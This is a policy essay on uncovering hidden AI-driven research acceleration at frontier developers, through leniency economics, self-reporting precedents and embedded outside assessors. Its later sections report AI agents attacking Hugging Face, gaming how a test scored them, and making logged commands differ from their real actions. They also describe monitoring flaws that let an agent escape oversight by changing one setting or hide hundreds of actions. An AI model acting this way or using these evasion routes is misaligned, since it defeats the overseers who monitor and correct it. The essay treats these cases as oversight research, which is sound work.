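A regulator can also fail because its government benefits from leaving a company alone. California has unusually strong reasons to do so. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Officials would be more comfortable not asking whether one of these companies had doubled its pace, because if they learned that it had, they might have to recommend safeguards that would slow it down.

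The US government has a different motive. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, and in 2025 he signed an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. A president who believes the country is in a race with China may welcome news that an American company is accelerating and see no reason to share it. This resembles Kokotajlo's scenario, in which the company tells the president early and few others ever find out.

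SB 53 would not apply in that scenario. It makes exceptions for strict conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and for cases where federal law overrides it. A federal agency could write secrecy into the contract, and the developer could then argue that it no longer owed California a report on that work.

California's lawsuit is evidence against the most cynical view, because the state sued one of the two companies that helped its budget most. Voters elect California's attorney general separately from the governor, so Bonta does not answer to the person who has to balance that budget. Myrow reports that fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. Those states have much less AI investment to lose. A report sent to several governments, and to at least one attorney general, would be harder to suppress than one a single office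 keeps confidential.

Governments may act too slowly even when they are willing to act. In September 2026, the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the companies to agree on a common pace of development, verified by third parties, because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than government could act.

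## Leniency, amnesty and safe harbors for companies that report themselves

A government that cannot inspect a developer may still be able to persuade it to report itself. Leniency is a reduced penalty for a violator that does so, and full leniency is called amnesty. A safe harbor protects people or companies that have followed stated conditions and so have no violation to report. Antitrust, environmental and aviation authorities have offered such protections for decades. They work best when the violator has little left to gain by keeping quiet, but a developer that is hiding its acceleration often has more to gain.

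### When a violator reports itself

The standard analysis comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, an agency examines people at random and always finds out whether they have broken the rule. Let *p* be the chance of an examination and *F* the full penalty. A violator who keeps quiet pays *p* × *F* on average, while one who confesses pays a reduced penalty, *r*, for certain. If violators care only about the average cost, they confess when

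r ≤ p × F

For example, if the chance of detection is 20% and the full penalty is $100 million, keeping quiet costs $20 million on average. The violator will confess if the reduced penalty is $20 million or less.

Kaplow and Shavell recommend setting the fine for those who confess (*r*) equal to, or slightly below, the probability of being caught (*p*) times the fine for those who are caught (*F*). The expected fine for breaking the rule then stays about the same, so leniency doesn't encourage violations, and the agency saves the expense of investigating people who confess. A larger discount would weaken deterrence, and under full amnesty anyone could break the rule, confess and pay nothing.

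They also explain why some violators keep quiet in practice. The discount may be too small, or they may not realize that they have broken a rule, while others know that they are unlikely to be caught. A developer that lets only a few dozen employees see its best model has that last reason to keep quiet.

An agency may also investigate a real violation and fail to prove it. If investigations fail this way with probability *q*, the condition becomes *r* ≤ *p* × (1 − *q*) × *F*. For acceleration, *q* could be large, because honest estimates vary widely. If the chance of an investigation is 50% and the chance that it then succeeds is 40%, the company faces a 20% chance of a penalty. From here on, *p* means this combined chance.

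### The gain that a report would end

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, violators keep the benefit of what they did whether or not they confess. This is realistic for a factory that saved money last year by dumping waste, because confessing does not undo the saving. But much of a developer's gain from hiding acceleration is still to come, and a report could end that gain by alerting rivals or triggering safeguards.

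Let *G* be the gain that a report would end. A company that hides expects to make *G* − *p* × *F*, while one that reports loses *r*. It therefore reports only when

r + G ≤ p × F

This condition reverses the earlier one for when a company gains from concealment, and adds what the company loses by confessing. *F* should include only losses that the company could avoid by confessing, so it excludes the loss of customers who would leave however the news came out.

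With full amnesty, *r* is zero and the condition becomes *G* ≤ *p* × *F*. If *G* is larger than *p* × *F*, even full amnesty does not give the company enough reason to report itself.

Current fines are much too small to make amnesty attractive to a developer with a large gain. California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving the European Commission misleading information. For a hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. The table shows how likely detection would have to be for full amnesty to work.

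| Gain that a report would end | California, one violation ($1 million) | California, four false quarterly summaries ($4 million) | European Union ($1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.03% |
| $300 million | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough | 20% |
| $5 billion | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

The last row uses the $5 billion gain from the earlier invented example. At a 25% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be $20 billion, which is 40% of this company's revenue and 20,000 times California's maximum. At a 50% chance, it would have to be $10 billion. Even the EU's limit for price-fixing cartels, 10% of turnover, would be enough only if detection were certain. If exposure also eliminated the gain, the penalty needed at a 25% chance would fall to $15 billion.

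Besides imposing fines, the Commission can restrict a model in the European market or withdraw it. If losing that market for a year would cost the developer another $10 billion, *F* would rise to $11.5 billion, and amnesty would work with a detection chance of at least 43%. But the developer would have to believe that officials would withdraw a model that many European businesses depended on.

Amnesty also works only if there is an offense to forgive. Under the American state laws now in force, a developer that says nothing about acceleration may not be breaking any law. If so, *F* is zero, and a leniency program would achieve nothing until lawmakers required companies to report acceleration.

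### Why members of a cartel confess

Leniency's best-known success is against cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Since 1993, the US Department of Justice has automatically granted amnesty to the first member that comes forward before an investigation begins, and it can also grant amnesty after one has begun. Only one company per cartel can receive it.

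*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes the result of leniency as a "race to confess". The paper is mainly about collusion among AI agents, but it illustrates the idea with a European cartel of truck makers. MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. In 2016, the European Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion, with discounts that depended on when and how much they had cooperated.

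The race works because it raises *p*. Suppose a company in a cartel of two faces a fine of $100 million, and confessing would cost it $30 million in future cartel profits. If the authorities have a 15% chance of finding the cartel on their own, the expected penalty for keeping quiet is $15 million, so the company does not accept amnesty. If there is also a 20% chance that its partner confesses, the chance of exposure rises to 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%, and the expected penalty rises to $32 million, so the company does better to confess. Its partner can make the same calculation, so a little distrust can quickly give both companies a good reason to confess.

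It is hard to tell how well leniency works in practice. Harrington and Chang (2009), in *Birth and Death of Cartels*, point out that researchers can study only discovered cartels. If discoveries rise from 10 a year to 12, the authorities may be catching a larger share of cartels, or companies may be forming more of them.

*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) addressed this problem by modeling how cartel discoveries should change over time. If leniency helps the authorities catch cartels, discoveries should jump soon after it begins. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall because fewer are left to find. Using 20 years of US cases, Miller found results consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, since the number of undiscovered cartels remains unknown. Other research on American cartels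 found that the stronger amnesty policy had no significant effect on whether existing cartels broke up, but found some sign that fewer new ones formed.

Cartels can also adapt. Competition Policy International (2019), an antitrust publisher, asked whether leniency would stay effective if conspirators left no "paper trail" to prove their intent. A developer could create the same problem by never writing down an estimate of its acceleration.

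A developer can hide its acceleration without anyone else's agreement, so it has no partner who might confess first. A rival that confesses to its own acceleration reveals little about anyone else's. Amnesty will therefore work only if developers have some other reason to fear exposure.

### Finding someone for a developer to race

The law could make a company race its own employees by granting amnesty only if the company reports before any of them do. Suppose each employee who knows the truth has a 0.1% chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others. If 500 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 39%. If 30 know, it is about 3%. For full amnesty to work on a company with $5 billion to gain, the penalty would have to be about $13 billion in the first case and about $170 billion in the second. A race with employees is therefore much less effective against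 the small, secretive group that Kokotajlo worries about.

Employees influence each other's decisions about whether to report. One resignation might encourage others to speak, or loyalty might keep the whole group quiet. Payments to whistleblowers could make each employee more likely to report.

A race could also be unfair to an employee who first raises the problem inside the company, because management might rush to the regulator, collect the amnesty and take the credit. Under a rule the Justice Department announced in August 2024, a company that receives an internal complaint can still qualify for leniency if it reports the misconduct within 120 days, even if the employee has already gone to the department. This encourages companies to act on complaints, but 120 days is too long for reporting hidden acceleration. At an acceleration of 2, a company makes as much progress in 120 days as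 it used to make in eight months. A two-week deadline would be more suitable.

Two developers might also race to report if each knows something about the other's work. Researchers who change jobs sometimes bring news of what their former employer can do, and companies may share a cloud provider or work on a joint project. A regulator could offer amnesty to the first developer that reports its own acceleration and supplies evidence about another's. If the two had agreed to understate their figures, they would be in nearly the same position as a cartel. Such an amnesty could become important if developers agree on a common pace of development, as the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws have asked them to do, because several companies might then cheat together.

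Without such an agreement, a rival's evidence would often be rumor, and the rival would benefit from getting a competitor investigated. Developers might also respond by telling their own staff less.

One company's report can put pressure on others even if it doesn't mention them. If a developer reports an acceleration of 2, officials can ask why another company with equally good models reported 1.2. The second company then has more reason to correct its figure. The pressure is weakest on a developer that is far ahead, because officials have no similar company to compare it with.

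### What companies and pilots report about themselves

The United States has long used self-reporting programs in environmental protection and aviation. These programs differ in what they protect and who receives the reports.

| Program | What people report | Who receives it | Protection | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Audit Policy | Violations that a company finds in its own operations | EPA | No punitive fine, or a 75% reduction if the company has no systematic auditing program | Repeated violations, serious harm, and money saved by breaking the rules |
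| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Mistakes and dangerous events, reported mostly by pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew | NASA, which removes names | No suspension or fine from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations |
| FAA voluntary disclosure program | Violations by airlines and other companies the FAA licenses | FAA | No civil penalty | Deliberate violations and, usually, those the FAA already knew about |

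The EPA's policy on self-reported violations dates from 1995. A company had to disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it and correct it within 60. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations companies reported with those the EPA found through its usual enforcement from 1994 to 1999. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations but 17.0% of those the EPA found. Before any discount, the average fine was $5,674 for a self-reported violation, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's own administrative cases.

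The phone company GTE was typical of companies that reported themselves to the EPA. It disclosed 511 failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. The EPA spends most of its effort looking for other kinds of violations.

The structure of the discount may explain the pattern. The EPA forgives the punitive part of a fine but still collects the money the company saved by breaking the rules. If *x* is the share of the fine that the EPA forgives, a company does better to report when

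x > 1 − p

In GTE's case, the EPA forgave $2.38 million, or 98% of the fine, so reporting lowered the company's expected fine as long as the chance of detection was above about 2%. If a company had put off buying expensive pollution controls, the money it saved might account for half its fine, and it would report only if the chance of detection was above 50%. Pfaff and Sanchirico lacked the data to test this explanation properly. They also think companies might report minor violations to distract the EPA from serious ones.

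Hidden acceleration is more like the pollution controls that companies never bought than like the batteries. Suppose a developer has gained $5 billion from concealment and faces a punitive fine of $1.5 billion. On the EPA's terms, the government would forgive the fine but collect the gain, so a company that confessed would pay $5 billion instead of $6.5 billion. With a discount of only 23%, it would confess only if the chance of detection was above 77%.

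Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that industrial facilities that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them closely, and less likely to if they had poor records. They conclude that self-regulation can help but cannot replace traditional enforcement. In separate work, they found that facilities reported more of their own violations after recent inspections, although other researchers have found no such effect. For AI, the finding about poor records suggests that leniency would work least well on the company with the worst record of honesty.

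Aviation has had more success. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain that a crew from another airline had narrowly missed six weeks earlier. That crew's airline had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned pilots at other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to collect this kind of information and has since received more than two million reports. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, which can suspend their licenses. The FAA can still record a violation, but waives the penalty for someone who made an honest mistake, reported it within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years.

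A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude by mistake gains nothing from it, so *G* is close to zero, and a controller may have seen the error on radar. Even modest protection is then a good reason to report. The system is good evidence that people will admit to mistakes, but not that companies will give up a valuable advantage. Its anonymity would also be hard to copy, because NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, while anyone who follows AI could probably identify an unnamed frontier developer from a description of its models.

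The FAA's program for companies is a closer match, and one case shows how a regulator too friendly with a company can let a violation continue after the company discloses it. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown dozens of Boeing 737s without required inspections for cracks. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let the airline keep flying the planes for several more days. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and the agency then proposed a $10.2 million penalty. Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

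### Safe harbors for researchers and for developers

The best-known safe harbor proposals in AI would protect outsiders. Brundage and colleagues want to protect auditors and researchers who test models in good faith. The protection would cover lawsuits, which an auditor might fear from a developer whose share price fell after a critical report, and account suspensions, which a researcher might fear because they cut off access to the model. To qualify, people would have to follow disclosed rules for testing and publish their findings responsibly. The safe harbor would not cover anyone who stole or misused sensitive information, or whose conduct broke other laws. Developers could adopt much of this now by promising not to retaliate. Bommasani and colleagues also support safe harbors for outside evaluators.

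A safe harbor for researchers increases *p* because more people can look for problems without fear, while leniency for a developer reduces *r*. A government could sensibly offer both, but protecting researchers does little about hidden acceleration if they cannot access the internal models.

Brundage and colleagues are wary of protecting developers themselves through proposed liability shields, which would limit lawsuits against a developer that took certain steps, such as submitting to an audit. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model and the developer could not have prevented it even by following the best available practices. They warn that giving a company a broad shield in return for a superficial audit would leave almost everyone else worse off. Their recommendation includes no leniency for a developer that admits to misleading the public.

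A narrow safe harbor could still encourage developers to estimate acceleration honestly. A company would qualify if it had set out its method in advance, kept the records and promptly reported the range that management used for planning. The regulator could not punish it merely because the estimate turned out to be wrong. A company that reported 1.4-fold acceleration while planning around twofold would lose the protection.

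US securities law has a similar rule for forecasts. Since 1995, it has protected many forward-looking statements by public companies if the statements come with meaningful warnings, or if the person suing cannot prove that the company knew they were false. Congress excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic cannot use this protection for its S-1. Lawmakers who want franker estimates from developers could copy the rule but require proof of what management believed when it made the estimate.

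This kind of safe harbor would probably do more good than amnesty for large-scale concealment. It would help a company that understated its acceleration in August, discovered the mistake in September, gained little from it, and mainly fears being punished for correcting it.

### Terms that would suit acceleration

For developers that have already misled someone, the details of a leniency program determine whether it produces early reports or rewards delay.

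The deadline should depend on the company's records, because management can put off formally "discovering" a problem. For instance, the company might have 30 days from the first internal estimate above a threshold, even if executives had not accepted it. The discount should then shrink quickly. In the earlier example, a year of silence is worth $5 billion, or about $417 million a month. If the chance of exposure is 2% a month and the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, each month of waiting carries an expected fine of only $30 million. To remove the incentive to wait, the reduced penalty would have to rise by nearly $400 million a month. At that rate it would reach the maximum fine in less than four months, and the program could not discourage any further delay.

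Companies that seek amnesty should hand over their logs and internal estimates, and let investigators interview the staff who made them. Amnesty should cover only what the company discloses. Otherwise, a developer that internally estimates a 3x speedup could admit to 1.5x and avoid punishment for the rest.

The advantage a company has already gained is harder to deal with. Suppose concealment has earned a developer $3 billion and would earn it another $5 billion. The fine is $12 billion and the chance of detection is 40%. If the company keeps its past gain whatever happens, it hides, because the expected fine of $4.8 billion is less than the $5 billion it would still earn. If it would lose the past gain only when caught, *F* rises to $15 billion and the expected penalty to $6 billion, so it confesses under full amnesty.

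The regulator could then charge a company that confesses up to $1 billion, since *r* + *G* must not exceed $6 billion. If it demanded the whole $3 billion, the company would go back to hiding. To get an honest report in this example, the regulator must therefore let the company keep at least $2 billion of improper gains. If that seems unacceptable, the regulator could raise the chance of detection or the fine. Since it cannot make researchers forget what they have learned, it could take money instead, or bar the company from using the hidden model in its research for a few months.

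A company can lose less by reporting itself if the report is confidential. If it reports privately to a regulator, its rivals still do not know, so in the earlier example the company gives up only the $3 billion it was saving on safeguards and regulation. With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty for concealment needed to make full amnesty work falls from $20 billion to $12 billion. But the public learns nothing, at least for a while. A sensible compromise would be to publish the acceleration figure after a few months and keep the technical causes private for longer.

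A confession can also create evidence for private lawsuits. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that this may have discouraged companies from reporting illegal emissions to the EPA. A law could keep the confession itself out of court but let people prove the same facts from other evidence.

The EPA refuses leniency for repeated violations, which is reasonable when a company can fix a problem for good. But acceleration figures are due every few months, and a developer that used up its only amnesty would have no reason to admit the next false figure. A better rule would raise the reduced penalty with each confession but keep it below the expected penalty for staying silent.

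Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest reducing the fine whenever a company's own records help to prove a violation, even if the company did not report it. A developer would then have less reason to avoid measuring its acceleration. The reduction would have to be large enough to offset the extra risk that the records create.

### Confessing late or confessing trivia

A developer might conceal its acceleration until no rival could catch up, and only then ask for amnesty. This is a serious objection because, once the lead is secure, the developer gains almost nothing from further silence. *G* in the condition for reporting then falls toward zero, and even a small risk of punishment makes confessing worthwhile. An amnesty with no deadline is therefore most attractive to developers whose lead is already secure.

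A short deadline would deny full amnesty to a developer that reports only after gaining a decisive lead. The regulator could still offer a modest discount on the fine, since it is better for a government to learn of the lead late than never. But a developer with a secure lead might be able to ignore the remaining fine. The program therefore has to get developers to report earlier, while rivals are still close and customers still matter, even though reporting would then hurt the developer more.

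The EPA's experience supports the other objection, that companies will confess to trivial violations to gain goodwill or immunity. A developer might report dozens of missing log entries and leave out the model that doubled its pace. Kaplow and Shavell offer a partial answer in a version of their model with several kinds of violation. Let *R* be the reduced penalty for the worst violation and *r* the reduced penalty for whatever the company admits to. The agency should then examine the company with probability

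(R − r) / (F − r)

If the full penalty is $100 million and *R* is $20 million, the agency should examine 20% of companies that report nothing and 18.4% of those that admit to a small violation and pay a reduced penalty of $2 million. Admitting to a small violation hardly lowers a company's chance of being examined, so it is a poor way to hide something worse. Only a company that admits to the worst violation avoids further examination.

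In practice, regulators may find it hard to inspect companies that report themselves as often as those that don't, because a company that confesses often seems more trustworthy and officials have limited time. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose that the EPA publicly commit to doing so in some areas. A regulator of AI developers could make the same commitment. It could also require every application for leniency to include the company's current acceleration estimate, with its range, and a list of all its internal models. A developer that left out its fastest model would then have no protection if someone else reported the omission.

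## Outside assessors working inside the company

Leniency works only if a company fears discovery, and an outsider working in its offices has a better chance than most of finding a model missing from its list. Before 2026, outside assessors rarely had such access. They usually tested a nearly finished model through an API, a connection for sending the model requests and reading its answers. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided two versions of the model through an API, let METR read the model's raw reasoning and answered a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

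A test like this can show what a model can do, but not how much of the company's research it is doing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that many safety risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors every internal use.

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company with access to its systems, records and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first one at a frontier developer, which METR ran at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The system watched only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, so an agent could escape monitoring by changing one setting.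 METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

### Seven design choices

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, identify seven questions that a developer and its assessors should settle before they start. The last column of the table below adds what a company hiding its acceleration would want.

| Question | Recommendation | What a concealing company would prefer |
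|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and whether models are aligned | A scope that leaves out the pace of research |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with access like that of employees who do similar work | Documents that management selects |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | A few weeks |
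| When do they come? | They are always there, and investigate further after incidents or major changes | On dates the company picks |
| What terms apply? | Rules agreed in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection | A right to refuse requests without giving a reason |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redaction rights | A right to block the findings |
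| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior safety employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually a government agency | Management only |

The timing of assessors' visits affects how much a company can hide. If the company chooses the timing, it can invite assessors when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives management time to prepare documents and staff. Assessors could instead come whenever a model becomes much more capable, but they would depend on the company to tell them when that happens. Surprise visits are harder to prepare for, but they are difficult to organize at a company with many trade secrets to protect.

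Charnock and colleagues prefer to have assessors present continuously, as some other industries do. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant, and bank examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks. Continuous assessors would see the company before, during and after a speedup. But they might also grow too friendly with its staff, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that the assessors' coworkers based elsewhere review their findings.

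The three recommended subjects do not include acceleration, but an assessor could still learn a lot about it. Charnock and colleagues would have assessors examine records that include how quickly models are improving at AI research. They also think assessors could later check whether companies keep any promises about the pace of development.

### Checking a stated claim

Apollo Research published its own principles for embedded evaluations in September 2026. It begins with a specific claim that a developer needs to defend, then looks for evidence that would support or refute it. At OpenAI it will examine four claims, which thezvi lists:

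1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' control.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out such behavior.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

A specific claim is harder to defend with vague reassurance. A single attempt at subversion in the company's own logs would disprove the third claim, however good the company's safety policy looked. The method's weakness is that a company with something to hide can avoid making the relevant claim. None of these four claims would be false if AI had tripled the speed of OpenAI's research.

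The method would suit acceleration well if the law or the assessor chose the claims. For example, a developer might have to defend the claims that its list includes every model above a certain size, that it estimated acceleration using its strongest models, and that management plans around the same estimate it reports. An assessor could refute the last claim with one budget document, without determining the true acceleration.

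### What AI auditing takes from accountancy

Financial auditors have long had to check companies that can mislead them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, adapts financial auditing to AI. It was also the founding framework of AVERI, an institute. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI began work in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. The field is small, as his move illustrates, and a rule that excluded everyone with past ties to a developer would exclude many of the people who know what to look for.

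Accountancy mostly manages such ties through disclosure and waiting periods. According to Charnock and colleagues, American audit firms must describe in writing, before accepting a client and every year afterward, any relationship that might affect their independence. Senior audit staff must wait a year before taking a senior finance job at a client. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets minimum conditions for assessors, also says they should avoid significant commercial ties with the developer and any payment that depends on the result.

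Payment is the part of financial auditing least worth copying. Companies pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to keep them happy. Audit firms also have strong reasons to be careful, because regulators inspect the larger ones and investors can sue them. AI assessors face much less of this outside pressure. An assessor that refuses payment avoids one conflict of interest but may still want the company to invite it back.

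Accountants also tell readers how much assurance they are giving. A review of a company's accounts offers limited assurance, and a full audit offers reasonable assurance, which is higher but not certain. The four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose serve the same purpose, though no audit can yet reach the level that rules out important deception. An embedded assessment that draws on a lot of secret material but covers only a few agreed models would fall between levels 1 and 2, because level 2 requires examining the whole organization.

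### What six days on site could establish

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate what the agents had done. OpenAI planned for two days on site but later agreed to two more visits, six days in total, so that the researchers could clear up questions and examine a fuller set of records.

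They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. Three people reading only transcripts for six eight-hour days would have less than seven minutes for each one. So they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000. Mother Jones quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, saying the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

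The researchers also estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the records. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used tricks that made the recorded commands differ from what the agents actually did. The researchers could not question the model involved or look directly at the data from OpenAI's infrastructure.

Even so, they reached the useful conclusion that one of the agents' main motives was to understand how the test scored them. They could do this in six days because they already knew what had happened, roughly when, and which agents to look at. Someone looking for hidden acceleration would have no known attack to start from, and would have to compare a year of training runs and work out which gains came from AI. That job took METR 11 weeks at Anthropic and still produced a wide range of estimates.

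A separate exercise at OpenAI shows that outside assessors can find flaws within a few weeks when they examine a single system. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested the company's monitoring of its internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for an agent to hide hundreds of its actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The researchers had agreed not to independently disclose what OpenAI redacted, so readers could not tell whether anything important was missing.

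### The September pledges

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting a team of outside reviewers with "ongoing access". The reviewers would have desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessment staff. Anthropic could redact material that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. OpenAI's Sam Altman responded on September 12 by promising independent assessors employee-like access.

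Amodei's terms are good by the standards of the field, but the exception for commercial sensitivity is wide enough to cover the evidence about causes that Anthropic redacted from METR's November report. METR's work at Anthropic also fell short of the September description in that it ended on a fixed date and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. A permanent team with staff-level permissions would be considerably better.

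### OpenAI's agreements of November 16

OpenAI described its first agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company said the agreements also support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work against their developers without anyone noticing | Six people for four months, two public reports |
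| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader test of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a longer assessment planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Problems that arise during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

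UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access includes code, training data and intermediate versions of models. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI can withhold material that is technically infeasible to share, risky for security or valuable as intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data just because it is unflattering. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits publicly an essential part of the deal.

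Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

Critics said these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted that nobody could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators whom the company had recently fired, called the September promise "an awkward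 overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who runs its outside assurance work, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are well chosen and is glad the work is happening, but he agrees that it does not meet the pledge. He adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That omission matters because a company that ignored its own acceleration threshold would be violating those practices.

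### How a company could use these terms to hide acceleration

OpenAI may have sound reasons for all of its terms, and they don't show that it is hiding anything. The question is how much protection such terms would offer if a company were hiding something.

If OpenAI wanted to hide acceleration, the scope of METR's assessment would leave it little to do. METR will examine the behavior of models in one large training run. It could find serious misalignment there, or none, without learning whether research at OpenAI had sped up. Samples from that run may well reveal a very capable model, but METR can infer little about the pace of research from one model's ability unless it also knows when earlier models reached the same level.

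A company that controls its own schedule can more easily hide acceleration from assessors who stay only briefly. It could start using a stronger model the week after a six-week assessment ends. Waiting out a four-month visit would set the company back more, especially if it was already accelerating, and if the team were permanent, the company couldn't wait for it to leave.

Restrictions on publication are most damaging when they cover unreleased models, because acceleration shows up in those models first. At Anthropic, including unreleased models raised the measured acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement forbids it to publish results about such models. It will, however, give its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which would otherwise depend mainly on management for information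 about internal models.

Redaction is less harmful when readers know about it. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but Apollo can say how the removal affects its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the summer monitoring test. Readers could still get a conclusion about acceleration without the evidence for it, much as with METR's report on Anthropic.

Assessors who cannot read the company's Slack miss what staff write for each other rather than for outsiders. For example, an assessor who saw Anthropic's Slack polls would know to ask why staff reported a twelvefold gain in productivity when the official estimate of acceleration was much lower.

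The choice of interviewees affects an assessor's chance of learning about a hidden model. Suppose an assessor interviews 50 of a company's 5,000 employees, picked at random. The chance that at least one of them knows about the model depends on how many employees know. The last column assumes that each interviewee who knows has a 20% chance of mentioning it.

| Employees who know | Chance of interviewing at least one | Chance that at least one mentions it |
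|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 6% |
| 500 | 99% | 64% |

If management picks all 50, it can reduce both chances to almost nothing. OpenAI selects the people Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names and ask to speak to others. Random selection would help a lot if hundreds of people knew the secret, but it probably wouldn't expose one known to only 30.

### Finding a model that is not on the list

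Assessors can look for undisclosed models themselves. They can search for stored model files missing from the company's list, check which models its agents have called, and compare the computing power the company used with what its known projects account for. A large training run would be hard to hide from an assessor who could make all these checks, but a company could more easily label a smaller project as routine experiments, particularly if its records were poor. METR found that developers differ in how thoroughly they track internal computing use.

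An assessor who can access only an agreed set of models can make few of these checks. Employee-like access would help more, but companies keep most employees out of secret projects too, so an outsider with ordinary permissions might see no more than a typical engineer. To test whether the list is complete, assessors need to see the central accounts for computing power and storage, even if they can't open every project.

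The contract determines what an assessor can do after a discovery. Suppose an employee who is not on the approved list tells an Apollo assessor that OpenAI has a much stronger model than those it has disclosed. The assessor must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that person. Apollo can publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it in writing or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

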